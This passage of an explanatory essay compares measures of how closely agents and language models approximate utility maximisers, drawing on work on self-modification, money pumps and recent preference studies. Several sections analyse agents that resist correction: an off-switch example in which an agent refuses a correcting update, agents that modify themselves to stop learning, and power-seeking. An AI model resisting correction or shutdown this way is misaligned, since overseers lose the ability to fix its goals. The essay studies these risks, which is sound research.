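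The ε-optimal agent's limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches its ceiling at step 67, when the agent may lose everything, while the limit in the second column stays constant. The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The ε-optimal agent starts with the lower limit because its ε is an amount of total value, whereas ε in the second column is an error at every step.

Stronger discounting makes the growth faster. With a γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, again a thousandth of the maximum, the first limit would reach its ceiling at step 689.

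Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of the limit. At every step, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Each version of the agent appoints the next. With the numbers in the table, the original version and its first 65 successors choose the good action, and all later versions choose the bad one. The agent earns nothing from step 67 on, which is a loss of 10 measured from that step. Discounted to the start, the loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, so the agent is ε-optimal.

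Whether anything has gone wrong depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its developers care this little about later steps, they have lost less than 0.01. But they may discount only for convenience, for instance because planning far ahead takes too much computation. They would then care about the collapse at step 67 as much as one at step 1.

The limit applies to the average over all histories, so the loss in a particular history can be much larger. To adapt an example from the same paper, suppose the agent sees a red light after its first action with probability ε(1 − γ), and a green light otherwise. From then on, it earns 1 at every step if its next action is A and nothing if its next action is B. The agent appoints a successor that chooses A after green and B after red.

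With the same ε and γ as before, the red light appears with probability 0.001. If it does, the agent loses 10, measured from the second step, even though the average loss at that step can be at most 0.011. Measured from the start, the loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is less than ε. If ε were zero, the average loss would also be zero, so the agent could not lose anything in any history with positive probability. This gives a shorter proof of the theorem for exact maximisers.

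### Who has to be ε-optimal, and by whose standard?

The growth in the worst case depends on requiring ε-optimality only at the start. Past modifications don't affect what the agent can still achieve, so at any later history where the version in charge is ε-optimal, it loses at most ε compared with the original version. In the construction that collapses at step 67, the second version is already not ε-optimal. It is one step closer to the collapse, so its regret is 10 × 0.9⁶⁵, or about 0.0106.

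Testing the original version thoroughly is not enough. In this construction, a version's behaviour depends only on its place in the succession. If the original version took over after any history, 66 good steps would follow, so its regret would always be about 0.0096 and it would pass every test with an ε of 0.01. But the original version is in charge only at the first step, and these tests don't cover its successors.

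An agent that can't modify itself could also collapse at step 67 if its one policy included a rule to stop working then. But testing that policy at step 67 would reveal the problem, because the agent would still be using the same policy.

The utility function used to judge each version also has to stay the same. Suppose instead that each version must be ε-optimal only by its own utility function. The plant has a control that can be set anywhere from 0 to 1, and at every step each version earns 1 minus the distance between the actual setting and its favourite. The original version's favourite is 0. Every version sets the control to its own favourite and appoints a successor whose favourite is 1/9,000 higher.

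Each version loses 1/9,000 by its own standard at the next step, 2/9,000 at the one after, and so on. With a γ of 0.9, the discounted total is 90/9,000, or 0.01, so every version is ε-optimal by its own standard with an ε of 0.01. Yet after 9,000 steps the agent's favourite setting is 1, and it earns nothing by the original standard. This drift is much slower than exponential drift, but a rule that compares each version only with its predecessor never stops it.

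*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, similarly calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision. It says that the formal results on self-modification depend on their assumptions, and that researchers do not yet know how to check that requirements survive repeated revisions.

The assumptions behind the exponential bound are pessimistic. The agent can make any modification at any time, its errors fall wherever they do most damage, and no human can correct it. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that not every such agent will do this badly. For example, an agent that judged modifications correctly and made only those that gained more than ε would never cause a collapse. Both this agent and one that collapses can be ε-optimal at the start, so we can't tell them apart by ε-optimality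 alone.

Tětek and his co-authors leave open whether an agent aware of its own fallibility would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model the awareness wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

### Exact maximisers preserve their mistakes

The theorem for exact maximisers applies to any utility function, including a slightly wrong one. If an agent maximises Û instead of the U its developers intended, all its later versions perform as well under Û as the original. Its loss under U therefore stays within a limit determined by how close Û is to U, however often the agent modifies itself.

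In the worst case, the loss is the full 0.2 in the table. Random errors are not much better. If each of the agent's utilities is independently 0.01 too high or too low, with utilities capped at 1, an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions worth 1 and 0.98 can still have an expected loss of 0.05.

Exact maximisers with slightly wrong beliefs don't deteriorate either. If their probabilities for the next observation are always within 0.01 of the truth in total variation distance, their loss stays below about 1.65 out of 10 when γ is 0.9.

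An exact maximiser that discounts the future too heavily can have a very large loss even if that loss doesn't grow. Suppose one plan earns 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for seven steps and 1 at every later step. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 values the plans at 5.2 and 4.8, so it chooses the first. If the correct γ is 0.99, the plans are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses about 86 even though it never changes its goals.

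Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous in exact maximisers with imperfect knowledge than in agents that choose imperfectly. That is reasonable if, as they assume, nobody can correct the agent. But if developers can offer corrections, goal preservation becomes a disadvantage because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent with a wrong initial utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change it.

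The off-switch example shows how this happens. If the agent's utility function omits the developers' penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch, the update at the start of this section would correct the agent's behaviour, but the agent still refuses it. The refusal lowers utility by only 0.01 under the developers' function, but it does so in every period for as long as the agent runs. An agent with an ε of 0.04 might have accepted the correction.

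A related problem arises for agents that are supposed to learn their goals. If learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning, because learning would reduce the influence of its present function. It may also stop exploring if it currently believes that exploration lowers expected utility.

These results rely on modification-independence. If the agent's utility function adds 0.05 to every history in which the agent accepts the update, accepting is worth 1.01 and refusing is worth 1, so an exact maximiser accepts. Yet this function is within 0.05 of one that the agent would defend against any change. As with the off switch, the conclusion is robust to small errors in the utility function only if utility does not depend on the action in question.

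A designer could use this sensitivity in the other direction, to penalise all self-modification. Everitt and his co-authors advise against this because the penalty is unnecessary for a realistic agent and would block useful changes, such as those that save computing time.

### A small chance of changing goals at every step

If a maximiser never changes its goals, an agent at behavioural distance d from it changes its goals with probability at most d over the whole history, however long. This is the strongest guarantee any of the four measures provides for an agent that sometimes chooses imperfectly. But it requires the histories to record goal changes and the distance to be small over the entire time that matters.

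A small distance at each step is not enough to ensure that the agent keeps its goals. If it has a 1% chance of changing them at every step, its chance of keeping them for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000. For a 99% chance of keeping its goals for 100 steps, the agent's chance of changing them can be at most about 0.01% per step.

The arithmetic is the same as for single wrong actions, but a change of goals does more damage because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. An agent with a 1% chance of a harmless slip at each step makes one wrong choice in 100 steps on average. If it instead has a 1% chance at each step of permanently changing its goals, it spends on average about 37 of the 100 steps pursuing something else. Such a change may well be permanent, because if the new version is close to a maximiser of its new goal, it has the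 usual reason to resist a change back.

What the histories record also matters here. If they include only actions in the world, an agent could adopt a new utility function that agrees with the old one about everything in the first 100 steps and disagrees afterwards. Its distance from the maximiser would be zero throughout a 100-step test. If the histories instead record every detail of the agent's program, a maximiser that rewrites its code to run faster is at distance 1 from one that doesn't, although neither has changed its goals.

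### Can traders exploit a one-way change of goals?

An agent whose goals keep switching back and forth is an easy target for traders, but a single, permanent change offers them much less.

Suppose the plant agent values a backup generator at 15 while it wants the plant to keep running. Its goals then change, and it values the generator at only 10. A trader who sells it the generator for 15 before the change and buys it back for 10 afterwards makes 5. The trader can't repeat this, because the agent will never again pay more than 10. Over 1,000 trades, the agent's loss averages 0.005 per trade. The agent resembles Echenique's Alice, whose one unusual purchase traders could exploit only once. A trader who arrives after the change would find the agent perfectly consistent.

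Foresight can prevent even this loss, but only against some traders. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, examines a similar case in which the agent expects that its beliefs may change. A ticket pays 20 if some proposition is true. The agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance that something, such as brainwashing, will make it consider the proposition no more than 50% likely. On the supposition that this happens, it now considers the proposition 75% likely, which makes the ticket worth 15. A bookmaker offers three bets:

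- The agent pays 1 now and receives 5 if its beliefs change.
- The agent buys the ticket for 15 now, with a full refund if its beliefs don't change.
- If its beliefs do change, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket for 10.

Each bet looks at least fair to the agent at the time. If its beliefs don't change, it loses 1 on the first bet. If they do, it gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the ticket, so it is 1 worse off either way. The same figures work for a possible change of goals if we replace the ticket with the generator.

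An agent that foresees this can refuse the first two bets. It then loses nothing if the bookmaker buys back only tickets he has sold. But suppose he will make the third offer even to an agent that has no ticket and would have to pay out the 20 itself. Refusing the early bets then doesn't protect the agent, because it will still accept the third offer later. If the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet, the agent does better to take the early ones, even though it knows it will end up with a certain loss.

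This loss comes from the agent's change of mind. By its present beliefs, there is a 1/5 chance that it will later sell a ticket worth 15 for 10, so it faces an expected loss of 1 before it accepts any early bet. The early bets are fair, so they only turn the expected loss into a certain one. The agent would pay up to 1 to prevent the change of mind. A foreseen change of goals gives an agent the same incentive, and this incentive drives goal preservation in the model of Everitt and colleagues.

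Philosophers disagree about how much such cases prove. *Money Pump with Foresight*, an earlier paper by Rabinowicz, considers agents that reason backwards from their last choice to their first. Reasoning this way protects an agent with circular preferences from the standard money pump, but not from a trader who persists whatever the agent does. The comparison with changing beliefs makes Rabinowicz doubt that being exploitable is always a sign of irrationality. In *Exploitable Preference Changes*, McClennen (2009) objects that money pumps assume this backward reasoning, which he finds unconvincing in such situations.

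McClennen's objection is weaker against the persistent bookmaker. Rabinowicz shows that the agent only has to believe that its early choices will affect neither the later offer nor its response to that offer. It doesn't have to work out what its later self will rationally do. Given that belief, accepting the early bets, with their bonuses, is better than refusing them, whatever happens later.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that agents can avoid exploitation, even in an infinite series of offers, if they conform to expected utility theory and use foresight. An agent whose utility function changes between offers isn't maximising a single function, so it isn't guaranteed the same protection.

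The agent could also avoid the loss by deciding on all the bets together, since it would see that the whole package would lose it 1. In Rabinowicz's view, bookmakers can exploit such an agent only because it makes its decisions one by one. But a later self with different beliefs or goals makes the last decision, and the earlier self may be unable to control that later self. An agent that chooses its own successors has this control, so it can prevent the change or appoint a successor that will refuse the offer. An agent without this control might still escape exploitation if no trader happens to deal with it both before and after the change. It would then lose nothing to traders even though its goals had changed completely.

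## How close do existing AI systems come on each measure?

Language models do well on simple tests of consistency, and a utility function fitted to some of their stated choices predicts most of the others. They look less like maximisers when researchers fix the goal in advance or check whether the fitted preferences affect the models' other behaviour. Several studies measure only a rough substitute for regret, utility distance or behavioural distance, and none seems to have scored the same systems on all four measures.

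### Exploitability

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied the economists' test for consumers to a language model. GPT made budget decisions in several domains, as did 347 people from a representative US sample in a parallel experiment. GPT's choices were highly consistent regardless of its randomness setting.

A simple rule of thumb can produce a perfect score. An agent that always spends half its budget on each of two goods gets a CCEI of 1, because this maximises the product of the two quantities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the CCEI can also equal 1 when the choices contain a cycle, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. A suitable way of eliciting the choices avoids this. The test only checks whether some utility function fits the choices, so it can't show which outcomes GPT favours or whether it would seek power to bring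 them about. As with the supermarket customers, a high score in one setting may not carry over to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

Bets provide a stricter test because the probabilities of related events must be logically consistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected probabilities for stock returns from 15 models and treated them as betting prices. They computed the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

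In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sell a third of a unit of the combined bet. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the trader keeps a third of the difference, or about 0.011. Andrews and Sarkar show that the best guaranteed profit always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent set, measured by the largest change to any one probability.

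Each model gave probabilities for 14 events for each of 100 stock-date pairs. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Chance variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's result, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

The profit also depended on how the questions were presented to the model. When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one reply, the profit almost disappeared. A trader who asks each question in a separate session can therefore exploit inconsistencies that would hardly arise if the model saw all the questions together. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the profit, in the worst cases about tenfold. Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect.

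These bets test whether a model's beliefs are consistent. An exact maximiser's beliefs must be, so a guaranteed profit against a model is evidence that it isn't one. But a model could have perfectly consistent probabilities and no goals, so a low score doesn't support any conclusion about power or goal preservation.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences more directly by having 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Each model faced 900 pairs of questions to answer and 720 pairs of work tasks from various occupations. For the questions, the probability that three randomly chosen options would form a cycle was lower in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between that probability and a general capability index.

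Some models strongly tended to choose whichever option appeared in a particular position. With these models excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the work tasks, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues argue that cycles are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent goals. This is right for exploitability, because a trader could profit from either. But cycles caused by position bias are weak evidence about a model's goals.

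The models tended to avoid tedious work and to favour questions similar to the topics they chose when free to write about anything. No option offered them more control over their future, so the results aren't evidence about whether they seek power. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck that comes closer to the off-switch example. In that experiment, a model tries to earn points in a game but faces a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earns the maximum.

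A direct money-pump test would offer a model a series of paid swaps and count its losses. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a related test, in which researchers ask a model which of two cards from a game it would rather have, for every pair in a set of six, and look for cycles. They then ask whether it wants to change its preferences to remove each cycle. Agreeing wouldn't show a failure to preserve a goal in the sense that the theorems require, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. The test doesn't charge for trades, so it can show that a money pump is possible but not how much the model would lose.

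### Fit to a utility function

To measure utility distance, researchers need to know both the function a system maximises and the one its developers intended. Most studies estimate only the first, by fitting it to choices already observed.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak. Their statistical model gives each outcome a score, adds random noise to both scores for each choice, and picks the outcome with the higher total. They found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single utility function better, and concluded that these models have increasingly coherent values.

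In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. Three concerned lives saved in different countries, religions or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The fitted functions predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy, and never below 88.9%. This accuracy doesn't determine a regret or a utility distance, because the wrong predictions might all concern outcomes that the model valued almost equally, or might include some serious reversals.

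The forced-choice method makes a model pick an option even if it has no preference, and the model may then choose an option based on its position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates how models trade price against other features, reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. A utility function fitted to the Llama model's answers would describe only the order of the options. Forced choice also hides preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because an agent with a gap still has to name one of the two. To detect a gap, researchers would have to add a small bonus to one option and check whether the choice became predictable.

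*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model has one ranking and that noise explains any inconsistency in its choices. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the usual statistical models imply that it chooses A over C at least 80% of the time. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b violated this rule in a set of moral dilemmas, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. If its choices come from several rankings, it has no single utility function whose distance from the intended one we could measure.

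One can easily find a utility function that fits a single choice by a language model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the standard rule for picking the next token is equivalent to maximising utility plus random noise, with the model's internal scores as the utilities. This is true of any model that uses the rule, however erratic, much as every policy maximises some utility function. The claim that a model maximises utility becomes testable only when the same utilities have to explain its choices from different sets of options.

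Buchanan and Foster tested this on 12 models that answered without reasoning first. Each chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The table gives the transitivity and independence scores for five of the models, with 1 as the best possible score. Transitivity measures whether a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Independence measures whether the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same after the researchers add a third that is clearly worse.

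| Model | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 |

The rankings were mostly stable, but the strength of the preferences varied. This variation changes choices only when two portfolios are almost equally attractive. The transitivity scores correct for position bias by combining the results from both orders of presentation. A trader who controls the order faces the uncorrected choices, so the scores may make the models look harder to exploit than they are.

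All 12 models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned one open-weight model to match preset levels of risk aversion with high precision. So developers can change a model's fitted utility function through training. This isn't evidence against goal preservation, because the model had no opportunity to refuse the training.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closest to measuring utility distance, because in part of their study they specified the intended function themselves. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to estimate the probability of disease. They then fitted the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. The table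 shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal under different penalties.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The models were poor at describing their own objectives. They also looked much more like maximisers when the prompt restated their own probability estimates. But a high fitted score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is weighing trade-offs. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and always deferring is optimal if the penalty for it is close to zero.

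In another part of the study, the prompt specified which costs the models should use. The fitted costs usually moved towards the specified ones, but sometimes stopped short or overshot. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. We can't apply the earlier 2δ bound to these errors because it assumes exact maximisation, and only 74% to 77% of the models' decisions were optimal even under the costs fitted after the instruction.

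A model that adopts new costs on request doesn't seem to be preserving its goals. But its underlying goal might be to follow instructions, in which case adopting the new costs leaves that goal unchanged. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Achieved value

When researchers fix the goal beforehand, a low score is ambiguous because the model may have been unable to do better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what its abilities would allow. Suppose a perfect agent would score 1 on a task, and a model could score 0.8 by fully using its separate abilities but actually scores 0.5. Its regret is 0.5 compared with the perfect agent, but only 0.3 compared with its own potential.

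The study set four tasks for models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Comparing a model with its own potential is also the right approach for predicting whether it will seek power, because it can't carry out a policy that includes an action beyond its abilities. But the prediction also requires the margin of the power-seeking action. A model that falls 0.3 short of its potential on a task without an off switch might or might not disable an off switch that it could reach.

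*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested how an agent responds when its environment changes. Changes that left the task equally difficult had little effect, and the agent coped well with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. However, it was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. Instrumental convergence can apply only to agents that can pursue intermediate goals. The experiment shows that the agent can do this for goals the researchers assigned, but not that it tends to acquire the same resources whatever its final goal.

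The irrelevant cues can also increase behavioural distance. An agent that stays close to the best policy in a test environment without such cues may depart from it when something that merely looks like a goal appears.

### Are the errors systematic or random?

Measuring behavioural distance requires a maximiser's policy for comparison, which is rarely available outside small problems. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a related property, whether a model that fails at a task fails the same way each time.

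Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's average squared error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. Average squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The bias is the difference between the average answer and the correct one, and the variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. If the correct answer is 10 and a model's answers average 12 with a variance of 1, the squared bias is 4, the total error is 5, and the error-incoherence is 20%.

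"The Hot Mess of AI" reports that error-incoherence grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models tested. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so the paper suggests that larger models alone are unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. However, Wang and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models.

An agent that exactly maximises a wrong utility function would normally err in the same direction every time, so most of its error would be bias. The growing share of variance is therefore some evidence against the idea that current models steadily pursue one wrong goal through long tasks. But variance's share of the error can grow even when both bias and variance shrink. If the squared bias in the example fell from 4 to 0.5 and the variance from 1 to 0.5, error-incoherence would rise from 20% to 50%.

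Random failures don't rule out power-seeking either, because an agent that sometimes fails to act like a power-seeking maximiser still seeks power the rest of the time. The measure also compares separate attempts at the same task, so it can't detect changes in a model's goals during an attempt.

### High on one measure and low on another

Zhou and Ackerman provide the clearest case. After fitting utility functions to their seven models, they had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three language models that couldn't see the promise then judged which piece was better in each of 8,400 pairs.

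Excluding ties, work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The fitted utility functions predicted the models' stated choices almost perfectly, but the models did not do detectably better work for outcomes they preferred.

The models were capable of better work than they produced by default. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort to the prompt, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons with work done without it. The models also responded to the promised outcomes, since work that would benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised nothing.

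The models may not have believed the promise, or may have expected extra effort to make little difference to their chances of winning. A maximiser with either belief would have little reason to work harder. The experiment also covers only short writing tasks. Even so, it is good evidence that we can't infer from a well-fitting utility function that a model will work to increase that utility, let alone seek power to do so.

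*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in economic games. It considered only the final round of each game, where models have no later moves to plan for and their preferences should determine the choice more directly. Preferences fitted to the models' answers outside the games still mispredicted the outcomes, most consistently the models' own monetary payoffs. Asking a model to choose between hypothetical outcomes may therefore be an unreliable way to estimate its interest in resources.

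Andrews and Sarkar also measured how accurate the forecasts were, which allows a comparison between exploitability and achieved value. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the 15 models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. Two models that forecast almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much a trader can extract from them. Several of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which makes the accuracy scores less reliable than the profits.

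GPT-OSS-120B was the least exploitable forecaster in that study, yet the smaller gpt-oss-20b is the model whose moral choices didn't fit a single ranking. The two models also answered very different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.
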